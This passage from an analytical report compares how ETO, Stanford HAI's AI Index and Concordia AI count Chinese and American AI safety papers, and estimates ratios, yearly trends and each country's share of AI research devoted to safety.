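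China's share in the AI Index for 2024 is twice its share in ETO's current release, but its ratio to the United States is lower because the American share differs even more, at 62% in the AI Index and 21% in ETO's release. The shares differ partly because articles with no known country lower both of ETO's figures, so the ratio is better for comparing counts.

For 2019 to 2024, the AI Index figures give a ratio of 0.35, well below ETO's 0.57, so Stanford HAI's 2.06 doesn't show that its method favours China. Any explanation has to account for both the moderate gap between the two methods over those six years and the very large gap between 2025 and all earlier years.

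### Six test papers

Following individual papers through the rules shows which rule causes a difference, which the totals alone don't show. Three of the papers below are real, and Concordia AI describes them in *The State of AI Safety in China*. The other three are invented, with all authors at one Chinese university. "Open" means the published rules don't settle the outcome.

| Paper | ETO | AI Index | Concordia AI | What decides |
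|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in language-model agents (Peking University and WeChat AI) | Counted for China | Counted for China if one of the six conferences accepted it | Counted for China | Venue |
| Unlearning in language models (ByteDance staff in the United States) | Probably counted, country open | Counted if accepted, country open | Counted for China | Country rule |
| Misuse of AI in chemistry (Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China) | Probably counted for China, American credit open | Left out as a preprint | Counted for China | Venue and country rule |
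| Attacks on a small image classifier | Counted for China | Counted for China if accepted | Left out | Topic rule |
| Privacy-preserving learning | Usually left out | Counted for China if accepted | Left out | Topic rule |
| Language-model safety, published only in Chinese | Counted for China if it is in the corpus with an English title or abstract | Left out | Open | Language rule |

The backdoor paper is the simplest case. Both institutions are Chinese, and ETO credits a country only once per article, however many of its institutions appear. Stanford HAI would count the paper only if it appeared at one of the six conferences it covers and matched a keyword. "Backdoor" isn't on Stanford HAI's list, but "attacks" is. Almost every paper on backdoors uses the word "attacks" somewhere, but an abstract might mention only "threats", and Stanford HAI doesn't state whether it searched whole papers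 or only titles and abstracts.

ByteDance's unlearning paper fits all three topic rules, but under different labels. Concordia AI classifies it as alignment, while Stanford HAI lists "machine unlearning" as a privacy keyword. ETO would probably include a method for removing harmful behaviour from a model, but its privacy exclusion might rule out a method for deleting personal data.

The unlearning paper is harder to assign to a country. Concordia AI counts ByteDance's team as Chinese but leaves it off a map of where the groups work, so it evidently classifies teams by who owns the laboratory. If ETO's software matched these authors to ByteDance's main registry entry, the paper would probably count as Chinese, even with a Californian address on the first page. Without a match, a model would estimate the country and might choose the United States. Stanford HAI has published no rule for such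 cases.

The chemistry paper has the reverse problem, because ETO may also credit it to the United States even if every author worked in China. ETO credits it to China because one of its institutions is the University of Science and Technology of China. The other is Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory of a company that ETO lists as American. If ETO's software treats the laboratory as part of Microsoft, both countries get a credit. If the laboratory has its own registry entry in China, only China gets one.

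Whether the chemistry paper's topic counts as safety is less clear under ETO's definition than under Concordia AI's, because ETO defines safety by what a system's makers intend. A chemistry model that helps someone make a poison may be doing what its user asked. But ETO told the staff who labelled articles to assume that makers don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn, so the poison is an unintended result and the paper qualifies.

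Concordia AI would judge the image classifier study only by the size and generality of the model. Its 2024 report includes a study in which researchers at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI used altered images to attack Bard and GPT-4V, two large commercial models. The same attack on a small classifier would not qualify. ETO would count both studies. Stanford HAI might miss either one if the paper used only the term "robustness", which HAI names as a dimension of responsible AI but leaves out of its keywords.

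The counts differ most clearly in how they treat the privacy paper. Stanford HAI includes "privacy-preserving" among its keywords, while ETO's definition excludes most such work and Concordia AI leaves out research on both small models and data security.

The article in Chinese needs only a translated title to meet ETO's language rule, but it must also be in one of ETO's sources, which leave out many journals available only in China. Concordia AI's published selection rules require a substantial Chinese contribution and a frontier model. They don't mention language, so it's unclear whether the article would be counted.

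If these six papers were all the safety research China produced in a year, ETO would count three to five of them, Concordia AI three or four, and Stanford HAI zero to four. ETO and Concordia AI could both report three papers and have only two in common, so similar totals don't prove that two counts measure the same thing.

The table also shows ETO's results as if its classifier always applied the definition correctly, but the classifier misses about a fifth of safety articles. Four of the test papers clearly or probably meet the definition. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, there is a 59% chance that it misses at least one of the four.

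Concordia AI's papers are not a subset of ETO's, either. Concordia AI includes work on using language models to detect deepfakes, by a team that includes an institution in Shenzhen. ETO usually excludes research that uses AI to solve problems in other fields, so it might leave that paper out. Subtracting Concordia AI's total from ETO's therefore doesn't show how many Chinese safety papers concern ordinary models.

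### How far each cause can move the ratio

The next table ranks the causes by their likely effect on the China-to-US ratio. Some rows use published figures, and others rely on assumptions because the real numbers are unavailable.

| Cause | Change | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled years | AI Index: use 2025 alone instead of 2019–2024 | 0.35 | 2.06 |
| Topic boundary | ETO: leave out research on attacks, or include all of it (assuming half is already in the count) | 0.57 | 0.26 or 0.76 |
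| Venue | Six conferences instead of ETO's corpus, 2019–2024 (the topic rule also changes) | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Language | ETO: add Chinese-only articles equal to a quarter of China's total (invented) | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Country assignment | ETO: assign 12,000 articles that have no country (invented) | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| Citation filter | ETO: use only top-cited papers | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The choice of years has the largest effect, and a more recent period favours China. ETO's data show this even without the AI Index's puzzling 2025 figures. According to ETO, Chinese output in 2024 was 4.65 times its 2019 level and American output was 1.66 times, so the ratio of Chinese to American output was 2.8 times as high in 2024 as in 2019. If output in each country grew at a steady rate, the pooled ratio of 0.57 implies a ratio of about 0.30 in 2019 and 0.85 in 2024.

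Matching the years more closely does not reduce the disagreement, which is larger for 2024 alone than for the six years combined. The 2024 ratio is about 0.85 as estimated from ETO's data and 0.41 in the AI Index. Late records could change the ETO estimate, but only if they arrived faster for one country than for the other.

This ranking of causes depends on the AI Index's figures for 2025 being roughly right. If they are wrong, the error is most likely in the country data, and country assignment would then be the largest cause of disagreement. But to bring the 2025 ratio down to its 2024 level, Stanford HAI would have to move about 460 papers from China to the United States, more than half of China's total.

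### Where the topic boundary falls

The definition of AI safety matters so much because China's position varies by topic. China leads in ETO's separate count of adversarial machine learning, and the safety count includes only some of those articles. The table shows how the safety ratio would change if ETO excluded or included all of them, assuming the safety count already includes the same percentage of each country's adversarial articles.

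| Adversarial articles already in the safety count | Ratio if ETO left them all out | Ratio now | Ratio if ETO included them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

If half are already included, this one decision raises China's count from about a quarter of the United States' count to three quarters, with the same corpus, years and country rule. The right-hand column is probably too high, because some of the adversarial articles have little to do with attacks.

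Privacy has a smaller effect. If none of ETO's articles on AI and information privacy is in the safety count already, adding them gives

(6,772 + 1,781) ÷ (11,829 + 1,255) = 0.65.

Including privacy research should make Stanford HAI's definition more favourable to China than ETO's, but Stanford HAI's ratio for 2019 to 2024 is lower. Privacy therefore can't explain the gap between the two methods. Stanford HAI's narrow choice of conferences is a more likely reason.

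Nobody can tell which way Concordia AI's boundary would move the ratio, because there is no American count under the same rule. Restricting ETO's count to frontier models would remove much research on image classifiers, where China is strong, but also American work on fairness and explainability in ordinary systems.

### Language and venue

Including research published only in Chinese would almost certainly raise the ratio, because very few American researchers publish in Chinese. The size of the effect is unknown. In ETO's current release, China would need another 5,057 articles, or 75% more than it has, to match the United States. That seems like a lot for a field whose leading conferences and best-known papers are in English. Toner and Acharya's search with Chinese keywords also found no additional clusters, though their data ended around 2020.

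If ETO required an English abstract as well as a title, it would exclude many more articles. ETO reports that, across all subjects, 68% of the articles in its corpus have an English title but only 41% have an English abstract. The figures for AI are probably higher.

Many records have no abstract in any language, so the classifier may have to rely on the title alone for some articles. A title such as "A robust method for traffic sign recognition" could belong to a safety paper or an ordinary engineering paper. If Chinese records lack English abstracts more often than American ones, the classifier would make more mistakes on Chinese articles. It could miss safety papers or include unrelated ones, so China's count could end up too low or too high.

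Restricting a count to selective conferences lowered China's ratio before 2025. In 2025 it may have raised the ratio, but no broader count covers that year yet. If ETO's figures for 2025 also show a sharp fall in American output, the AI Index's reversal will look much more credible. If they show the ratio still rising gradually, that would suggest that something unusual happened at the six conferences or in Stanford HAI's data.

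### Country assignment

Full counting can't be the reason that the two ratios disagree, because it pulls both toward 1, and fractional counting would push them further apart. Suppose that 1,500 of ETO's articles and 100 of the AI Index's papers for 2025 have both Chinese and American authors. Splitting the credit for these evenly would lower ETO's ratio from 0.57 to 0.54 and raise the AI Index's from 2.06 to 2.22.

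The nationality of companies also matters less than the ByteDance and Microsoft examples suggest. ETO credits Microsoft with 326 safety articles. Counting all of them as Chinese instead of American would raise the ratio only to 0.62. Counting every article from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as American would lower it to 0.53. Any reasonable correction would be far smaller, since most of each company's researchers work in its home country. Company nationality matters more in Concordia AI's smaller database, where one laboratory can supply a noticeable share of a month's papers.

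Counting Hong Kong with mainland China could have a somewhat larger effect on the AI Index ratio. If none of Hong Kong's 98 papers for 2025 had an author in mainland China, the ratio would rise from 2.06 to 2.31. Any joint papers would make the increase smaller.

Articles with no known country are a bigger problem, and they help explain why ETO's releases disagree. ETO updated its data sources and its method for matching organisations in October 2025, between its second and current releases. The ratio rose from 0.40 to 0.57, but it would have risen only to 0.50 if the American total had stayed at about 13,500 instead of falling.

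The old American total may have been too high, which would make the earlier ratios too low. Or the current release may miss a larger share of American articles than of Chinese ones, which would make its ratio of 0.57 too high. Either error would exaggerate the change between releases.

### The citation filter

Counting only highly cited papers hardly changes the ratio of China's share to the American share in any of ETO's releases. China's share rises from 12% of all articles to 16% of top-cited papers, and the American share rises in almost the same proportion, from 21% to 30%. Two reports may seem to disagree if one gives China's share as 12% and the other as 16%.

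Weighting articles by citations changes the comparison more than filtering them does. Multiplying each country's article count by its average citations per article gives about 240,000 citations for China and 569,000 for the United States, a ratio of 0.42. Because Chinese articles are newer on average, this ratio probably understates the relative influence of recent Chinese work.

### Gaps in the data

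The doubt about the AI Index is the easiest to resolve. The conferences publish the papers they accept, Stanford HAI publishes its keywords, and the papers normally list their authors' institutions. Someone could rebuild an approximate list for 2025 and check a random sample of 300 papers by hand. Each country's share would then have a margin of error of less than six percentage points, which is precise enough to test whether China had 53% and the United States 26%.

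Outsiders can't do the same for ETO, because its licences prevent it from publishing its corpus. Only ETO can determine how many of its safety articles have no country, or how many of its adversarial articles are also in the safety count. Both numbers could change the ratio substantially. Breaking down the articles without a country by publisher or database could also show whether they are more likely to be American or Chinese.

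No published data can show how much safety research appears only in Chinese. Counting it would require access to Chinese databases, a classifier tested on Chinese text, and a way to separate safety from security, since the usual Chinese term covers both. Leaving this research out is more likely to make ETO's ratio for China too low than too high.

For frontier safety, the papers are mostly public, but nobody has applied Concordia AI's rules to American ones.

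All the ratios leave out unpublished research, so they overstate China's relative output if American companies withhold a larger share of their safety work than Chinese companies do, and understate it if the reverse is true.

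## What the counts show about the trend since 2018

China's output of AI safety papers has grown much faster than that of the United States since 2018. If output in each country grew at a steady rate, ETO's figures imply that China published 30% as many articles as the United States in 2019 and 85% as many in 2024. The counts differ on whether China has since moved ahead.

### Why ETO's releases are not a time series

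Changes in ETO's data account for part of the fall in the American share across its three releases, as a simple test shows.

ETO's second release covers 2018 to 2023, and its current one drops 2018 and adds 2024. The American total fell from about 13,500 in the second release to 11,829 in the current one. If the data for the five shared years hadn't changed, that fall would mean American researchers published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018.

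That is hard to reconcile with the 66% growth that ETO reports for the United States from 2019 to 2024. If that growth was steady, American output was about 1,510 articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024. Output in 2018 would then have to have been about 4,200 and fallen by almost two thirds in one year. The whole world may not have published that many articles in 2018, since assuming steady growth in the second release gives about 3,300 worldwide. ETO must have revised its data between the two releases.

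Much of the fall in the American count probably comes from articles that ETO had wrongly credited to the United States or can no longer link to it. When ETO introduced its new affiliation data in 2025, it warned that correcting countries and institutions had lowered some publication counts. But the same update added more than 3.5 million country affiliations across all subjects, which by itself would have raised national counts. Dropping Web of Science can't fully explain the American fall, because a loss of 7% would remove only about 950 of the 13,500 articles, too few even if American output had not grown.

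### Estimating the yearly figures

ETO's tables give each country's six-year total and growth rate, which are enough for a rough yearly estimate.

The estimate depends on what ETO means by growth. ETO doesn't define the term on its AI safety page, but it describes a field that grew 165% between 2019 and 2024 as having more than doubled, so it evidently compares the last year with the first. DailyAI interpreted the first release the same way.

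American output in 2024 was therefore 1.66 times its 2019 level, and Chinese output was 4.65 times its 2019 level. If output rose by the same percentage in each of the five years, the yearly multiplier *r* is the fifth root of those numbers, 1.107 for the United States and 1.360 for China. For a six-year total *T*,

output in 2019 = *T* × (*r* − 1) ÷ (*r*⁶ − 1).

Multiplying the result by *r* gives 2020, and so on.

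| | China | United States | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 460 | 1,510 | 0.30 |
| 2020 | 620 | 1,670 | 0.37 |
| 2021 | 850 | 1,850 | 0.46 |
| 2022 | 1,150 | 2,040 | 0.56 |
| 2023 | 1,570 | 2,260 | 0.69 |
| 2024 | 2,130 | 2,500 | 0.85 |

These numbers are illustrative, and ETO's actual yearly counts are preferable where available. ETO refers readers who want national trends in AI safety to its Country Activity Tracker. The tracker's dataset, *Country AI Activity Metrics*, is free to download. It gives article counts by country, field and year, and marks years that are still incomplete.

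Output probably didn't grow at a steady rate. For example, ETO reported an especially big jump in worldwide output in 2023. The next table keeps the same totals and growth rates but changes when the growth happened.

| When the growth happened | Ratio in 2019 | Ratio in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Same percentage every year | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Same number of extra articles every year | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| All in 2020, in both countries | 0.22 | 0.62 |
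| All in 2024, in both countries | 0.40 | 1.11 |
| China's all in 2020, America's all in 2024 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| China's all in 2024, America's all in 2020 | 0.55 | 1.55 |

The last four rows are extreme cases, and the truth is probably closer to the first two. Still, they show that ETO's published totals and growth rates are consistent with a small Chinese lead by 2024 if most of China's growth came late. In every row, the 2024 ratio is about 2.8 times the 2019 ratio, because the timing of growth doesn't change each country's total growth.

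Extending the steady estimates back to 2017 gives an idea of what the earlier releases would have looked like with the current data.

| Period | US, as released | US, estimated | China, as released | China, estimated | Ratio, as released | Ratio, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 12,000 | 9,700 | 3,600 | 3,700 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 2018–2023 | 13,500 | 10,700 | 5,400 | 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
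| 2019–2024 | 11,829 | 11,829 | 6,772 | 6,772 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The Chinese estimates are within about 8% of the earlier releases, while the American estimates are about a fifth lower. The revision therefore seems to have affected mainly American articles. The ratio of Chinese to American articles still rises in the estimated figures, but from 0.38 instead of 0.30.

An older figure also suggests that the first release had more American articles than the current data would give. Semafor reported that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, or about 8,600 papers. Subtracting these from the first release's 12,000 leaves about 3,400 for 2022, compared with the estimate of 2,040 from the current data. Because the 5% and the 12,000 are rounded, the 3,400 could be anywhere from about 2,200 to 4,600.

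Missing affiliations could distort the growth rates as well as the totals. Jahn studied more than 13 million articles and concluded that OpenAlex's affiliation coverage had declined, probably because publishers weren't supplying enough of this information to Crossref, the registry where they record their articles. If the gaps are worse for recent articles, ETO will have missed more of each country's output in 2024 than in 2019, and its growth rates will be too low. The ratio between the countries would change only if the gaps affected one more than the other.

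If both countries' output kept growing at the estimated rates, China would pass the United States in 2025, with about 2,890 articles to 2,770. But China's six-year total in ETO's data would pass the American one only in the release covering 2022 to 2027, which would appear in 2029 if ETO keeps to its recent schedule.

### How the trends compare

The table shows the ETO estimates alongside the AI Index and Concordia AI's count. The ETO figures for 2025 continue the steady trend.

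| | ETO: Chinese articles (estimate) | ETO: ratio (estimate) | AI Index: Chinese papers | AI Index: ratio | Concordia AI: Chinese papers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023, yearly average | 930 | 0.50 | 166 | 0.33 | – |
| 2023 | 1,570 | 0.69 | – | – | 7 |
| 2024 | 2,130 | 0.85 | 322 | 0.41 | 18 |
| 2025 | 2,890 | 1.05 | 812 | 2.06 | 36 (June) |
| 2026 | – | – | – | – | 57 (April) |

All three counts show fast growth in China. The AI Index and Concordia AI's count also show that growth sped up after 2023. In the AI Index, China had about twice as many papers in 2024 as in an average year from 2019 to 2023, and the number jumped in 2025. Concordia AI's monthly figures rose at a similar pace. ETO's figures are compatible with faster growth after 2023 but can't confirm it, because they consist of a six-year total and a single growth rate.

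Frontier safety research grew faster in percentage terms partly because it started from a small base. Concordia AI's count rose from 7 to 18 papers a month, or about 130 extra papers a year. Over the same period, ETO's estimate for Chinese articles rose by about 560. Even if all of Concordia AI's extra papers are also in ETO's count, frontier research accounts for less than a quarter of the growth in the broader field.

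The counts differ on whether and when China passed the United States. Stanford HAI's figures show it happening in 2025, when the ratio of Chinese to American papers at the six conferences rose fivefold in one year. ETO's estimates show the ratio rising by about 23% a year, a pace at which a fivefold increase would take almost eight years. If ETO's trend continued, China would also have passed the United States in 2025, but only narrowly. Concordia AI's count has no American figures, so it can't be used for this comparison.

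Counts of all AI research show no sign of a collapse in American publishing in 2025 that would explain the AI Index's sudden change. Poleg's online chart *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, based on OpenAlex data, puts China's share of AI papers in 2025 at about twice the American share. The same steady-growth calculation for all of ETO's AI articles gives a ratio of about 2.2 in 2024. The two sources define AI research differently, but their ratios are close. If American output on responsible AI really did halve, the cause was probably specific to that subject or to those six conferences.

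ETO's next release should help settle the question. If it covers 2020 to 2025 and both countries continued at their estimated rates, the six-year ratio of Chinese to American articles will be about 0.70. If ETO's counts instead changed as the AI Index's did in 2025, with American output halving and Chinese output rising two and a half times, the ratio will be about 1.0. Another revision of the affiliation data could make these outcomes harder to tell apart, so it would be worth first repeating the test on the years both releases cover.

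### Growth in publishing of every kind

Growth in Chinese safety papers need not mean greater interest in safety, because it could reflect growth in Chinese research generally. ETO's figures for AI articles of all kinds allow a fairly direct check. From 2019 to 2024, the number of these articles grew 119% in China and 35% in the United States. The table applies those rates to each country's estimated safety output for 2019.

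| | China | United States | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles in 2019 (estimate) | 460 | 1,510 | 0.30 |
| 2024, if safety had grown only as fast as all AI research | 1,000 | 2,040 | 0.49 |
| 2024 (estimate) | 2,130 | 2,500 | 0.85 |

General growth in AI publishing explains a little over a third of the rise in the ratio. That growth alone would have brought China to about 1,000 safety articles in 2024, less than half the estimated number. Chinese safety publishing therefore grew faster than Chinese AI publishing as a whole.

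But China has gained ground this quickly on other newer AI topics too. The last column below shows how many times higher the China-to-US ratio was in 2024 than in 2019, according to ETO's growth rates.

| Field | Growth in China | Growth in the United States | Increase in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 268% | 28% | 2.9 times |
| AI safety | 365% | 66% | 2.8 times |
| Adversarial machine learning | 105% | −9% | 2.3 times |
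| AI and information privacy | 504% | 183% | 2.1 times |
| All AI research | 119% | 35% | 1.6 times |

China gained on the United States as quickly in autonomy research, which includes work on self-driving vehicles, as in safety research. A general explanation, such as more Chinese researchers moving into newer areas of AI, is therefore at least as plausible as a particular turn towards safety. ETO's count doesn't explain why Chinese safety research grew faster than Chinese AI research as a whole.

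According to the AI Index, responsible AI has mostly stayed near 8% of accepted papers at the four general conferences since 2019, so the worldwide count has grown mainly because the conferences have accepted more papers. Stanford HAI would need to publish each country's total accepted papers at the same conferences to show whether the 2025 reversal was specific to responsible AI.

More recently, AI writing tools have let researchers produce papers faster, and by 2026 they had contributed to a rise in submissions. They may also raise China's count of English-language papers more than America's, because writing in English usually takes non-native speakers longer. A Chinese group that once published only in Chinese can now easily produce English versions of its papers, which would raise China's total in ETO's corpus without any additional research.

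This affects the three counts to different degrees. ETO's figures stop in 2024, before the later part of the rise. The AI Index runs to 2025 but counts only papers that conferences accepted, so a surge in weak submissions would mostly increase the number of rejections. Concordia AI's count is the most susceptible because it includes preprints and runs to April 2026.

Even so, AI tools are unlikely to explain all the growth in Concordia AI's figures. If the tools had doubled the number of papers groups produced from the same amount of research, the 57 papers in April 2026 would be equivalent to fewer than 30 without them. That is still well above the 2024 average of 18 a month.

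The boom in language models is a larger problem for interpreting Concordia AI's count. Worldwide research output on these models grew 886% from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO, and most papers on frontier safety are about them. Chinese safety papers could have multiplied simply because more Chinese researchers began working on language models. Concordia AI's figures can show that China now produces far more frontier safety papers than in 2023. Showing that safety is getting a larger share of Chinese researchers' attention would require comparing those figures with the number of Chinese papers on language models in the same months.

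## Safety research as a share of each country's AI research

Safety intensity is the percentage of a country's own AI papers that are about safety. ETO counts 459,932 AI articles from China and 261,681 from the United States for 2019 to 2024. Dividing each country's safety articles for the same years by these totals gives

China: 6,772 ÷ 459,932 = 1.5%

United States: 11,829 ÷ 261,681 = 4.5%

China published 0.57 times as many safety articles as the United States, but its safety intensity was only a third of the American figure.

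The two measures differ because China publishes 1.76 times as many AI articles as the United States. To match the American share, it would need 1.76 times as many safety articles, or about 20,800. China could therefore publish more safety articles than the United States and still devote a smaller share of its AI research to safety. This has already happened in two neighbouring topics. China has more articles than the United States on adversarial machine learning, but they make up 2.0% of its AI total, compared with 2.3% for the United States. It also has more articles on AI and information privacy, but their share is 0.39% in China and 0.48% in the United States.

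Some gaps in the data affect safety's share of a country's AI research less than they affect its count of safety articles. Articles published only in Chinese are missing from both China's safety total and its AI total, so including them would change the share only if safety were more or less common among them than among the articles in English.

Classifier errors are a bigger problem. Suppose ETO's classifier wrongly labels 0.5% of other AI articles as safety research in every country. China has far more of those articles, so about 2,300 of its 6,772 safety articles would be mistakes, compared with about 1,250 of the United States' 11,829. Removing them would lower the safety share to 1.0% for China and 4.0% for the United States, making China's share a quarter of the American one instead of a third. The 0.5% is hypothetical, but any false-positive rate that is the same in both countries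 makes China's share look larger relative to the American one than it is.

### The 5% and 1% figures

The most widely quoted shares come from a 2024 Semafor article based on ETO's data. It reported that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese papers. ETO's post on its first release covers 2017 to 2022 and gives neither percentage. Semafor also described ETO's 30,000 safety papers as five years of output, but ETO counted them over six years.

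The 5% and 1% apply only to 2017 to 2021, and because they are rounded, they don't establish that safety research's share was five times as large in the United States as in China. The American share could be anywhere from 4.5% to 5.5% and the Chinese share from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the true ratio could be as low as 3 or as high as 11.

Shares published by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) give a better estimate. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017 to 2022, 25% with Chinese authors (roughly 300,000) and 18% with American authors (roughly 216,000). The safety shares for the same release imply about 3,600 Chinese safety articles and 12,000 American ones. Safety research therefore made up about 1.2% of Chinese AI articles and 5.6% of American ones, so the American share was about 4.6 times the Chinese share.

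In the current release, the shares are 4.52% and 1.47%, a ratio of 3.1. They still round to 5% and 1%, so a reader who saw only whole numbers would miss the change.

### Relative specialisation

Relative specialisation compares a country's place in safety research with its place in AI research generally:

relative specialisation = share of safety papers ÷ share of all AI papers

Dividing a country's share of AI safety research by its share of all AI research gives 1 if the country is as prominent in safety as in AI as a whole. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's shares give 12 ÷ 25 = 0.48 for China and 21 ÷ 14 = 1.50 for the United States.

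Dividing a country's intensity by the worldwide intensity, about 3%, gives the same measure. This method is better for smaller countries because ETO rounds their shares to one digit. Canada's published shares of 3% and 2% would give 1.5, while its article counts give 1.1. The table uses the counts for the nine countries that appear in both of ETO's top-ten lists.

| Country | AI articles | Safety articles | Safety intensity | Relative specialisation |
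|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% | 1.48 |
| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% | 1.27 |
| Canada | 44,181 | 1,486 | 3.4% | 1.10 |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% | 1.05 |
| France | 40,424 | 1,159 | 2.9% | 0.94 |
| Italy | 42,216 | 1,047 | 2.5% | 0.81 |
| Japan | 57,389 | 931 | 1.6% | 0.53 |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% | 0.48 |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% | 0.41 |

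Safety research is also a low share of AI research in other Asian countries. India's share is lower than China's, and Japan's is almost the same. South Korea has 47,772 AI articles but isn't among the ten leading countries for safety, so its share must be below 2%. If Chinese policy or institutions alone explained China's low share, the low shares in the other three countries would be a coincidence.

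The relative specialisation values in the last column are probably all too low. Safety articles make up 2.5% of AI articles from the nine countries combined, but about 4% of the rest of ETO's totals, a higher share than in any of the nine except the United States. The rest includes articles with no known country, and safety articles seem to be missing a country more often than other AI articles. Measured against the nine countries alone, relative specialisation is 0.59 for China and 1.83 for the United States, and the ratio between them is unchanged.

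### Whether China's shortfall has narrowed

China's intensity has risen faster than the American one. Chinese safety output in 2024 was 4.65 times its 2019 level and Chinese AI output was 2.19 times, so safety intensity slightly more than doubled. In the United States it rose by 23%. Assuming steady growth, as in the earlier yearly estimates, gives a figure for each year:

| | China | United States | China's intensity ÷ American intensity |
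|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.9% | 4.0% | 0.23 |
| 2021 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 0.28 |
| 2024 | 1.9% | 5.0% | 0.39 |

China's shortfall has narrowed since 2021 as a proportion of the U.S. share, but in percentage points it has hardly changed and was still about 3 points in 2024. If both countries kept to these growth rates, China would pass the United States in the number of safety articles in 2025 but wouldn't match its safety share of AI research until about 2033.

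The gap between China and the world as a whole shows no sign of narrowing. China's relative specialisation was 0.48 in the 2017–2022 release and is still 0.48 in the current one. Safety has grown from about 2.5% to 3% of AI research worldwide, and China's share has risen in proportion. The American value fell from 2.2 to 1.5 between the same two releases, but ETO revised its affiliation data in between, so the growth rates within the current release are better evidence.

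### Shares from different sources

Dividing a country's share of safety research by its share of all AI research gives a meaningful measure of relative specialisation only if both shares come from the same corpus and years. With ETO's own AI shares for 2017 to 2022, American research is 4.6 times as specialised in safety as Chinese research. Using AI shares from a different source and year can make the ratio much larger. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts China at 35.91% of the world's AI publications in 2025 and the United States at 12.01%. Dividing the safety shares from ETO's first release, 12% for China and 40% for the United States, by these figures gives 0.33 and 3.3, a tenfold difference.

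The next table keeps ETO's current safety shares (12% and 21%) and changes only the source of the AI shares. Only the first row is a valid calculation.

| Source of the AI shares | Years | China's AI share | US AI share | China's result | US result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2019–2024 | 25% | 14% | 0.48 | 1.50 |
| Hung | 2020 | 20.6% | 18.5% | 0.58 | 1.14 |
| Hung | 2025 | 35.9% | 12.0% | 0.33 | 1.75 |
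| Stanford HAI | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 0.68 | 2.88 |

China's share in Hung's data rose from 21% to 36% in five years, so the share from a single recent year is a poor match for safety articles from 2019 to 2024. The 2025 figures are also provisional.

Hung and ETO also count papers differently. Hung uses OpenAlex data with fractional counting, while ETO uses full counting. Hung's definition of AI is narrower, since it includes work on computer vision or language processing only if OpenAlex also labels the paper as AI or machine learning. Only about 51% of the AI publications in OpenAlex have affiliation data, and Hung calculates shares from those publications alone. This raises every country's share compared with ETO's method, which keeps publications without affiliation data in the total.

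Stanford HAI also uses OpenAlex but keeps publications of unknown origin in its total. The proportion of these publications jumped to 39.3% in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes mainly to changes in the data. Including them lowers both countries' shares of AI research, so both look more specialised in safety than they are. Without them, China's share would be 29% and the American share 12%.

Stanford HAI's general AI shares can't serve as a denominator for its responsible AI count either, because that count covers six conferences, while the general figures cover computer science publications of all kinds.

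### Applied papers in the denominator

Publishing more AI papers on other topics lowers a country's safety intensity, even if its safety research doesn't change. If two countries each publish 1,000 safety papers and 24,000 other AI papers, both have an intensity of 4%. If one of them also publishes 50,000 papers on using AI to detect crop disease or inspect factory parts, its intensity falls to 1.3%, although it still produces as much safety research as the other.

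China publishes a great deal of applied work. Poleg compared the two countries on the twelve largest AI topics in OpenAlex and found China ahead in most of the applied ones. In ETO's count of AI articles by company, the electricity company State Grid ranks ahead of Baidu.

The objection is right that intensity doesn't measure effort, but it still describes how a country's published AI research, including applied papers, is distributed. Intensity is the measure to use for judging whether safety research is keeping pace with the rest of a country's AI work. Judging how much China adds to the world's knowledge of AI safety requires the count, because a safety result is equally useful however much other AI research its country publishes.

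China's large volume of applied AI research is also unlikely to explain the whole gap. China's safety share would equal the American share only if about 310,000 Chinese AI articles, two thirds of the country's total, were excluded and every American article were kept. American researchers also publish plenty of applied work. ETO credits the United States with 21% of the nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, and China with 15%. If none of those articles is about safety, removing them from both countries' AI totals would widen the gap, to about 5.4% for the United States and 1.6% for China.

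China has 33% of top-cited AI papers and 16% of top-cited safety papers, which gives a relative specialisation of 0.48, the same as for all papers. If large numbers of routine applied papers were the main reason for China's low figure, it should be higher among top-cited papers, where routine work is rarer. The American figure falls from 1.50 for all papers to 1.25 for top-cited papers.

Comparing similar institutions gives the objection more support. Safety research makes up 7.5% of the combined AI articles of the six American companies among ETO's ten leading publishers of safety research, and 4.1% of those of the three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The Chinese share is a little over half the American one, compared with a third in the national totals. Tsinghua University's share is also 4.1%, nearly three times China's average and not far below the American average. The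 leading American universities have higher shares. Carnegie Mellon's must be above 7.6%, because it has 646 safety articles and fewer AI articles than the 8,471 of the lowest-ranked institution in ETO's top ten for AI research.
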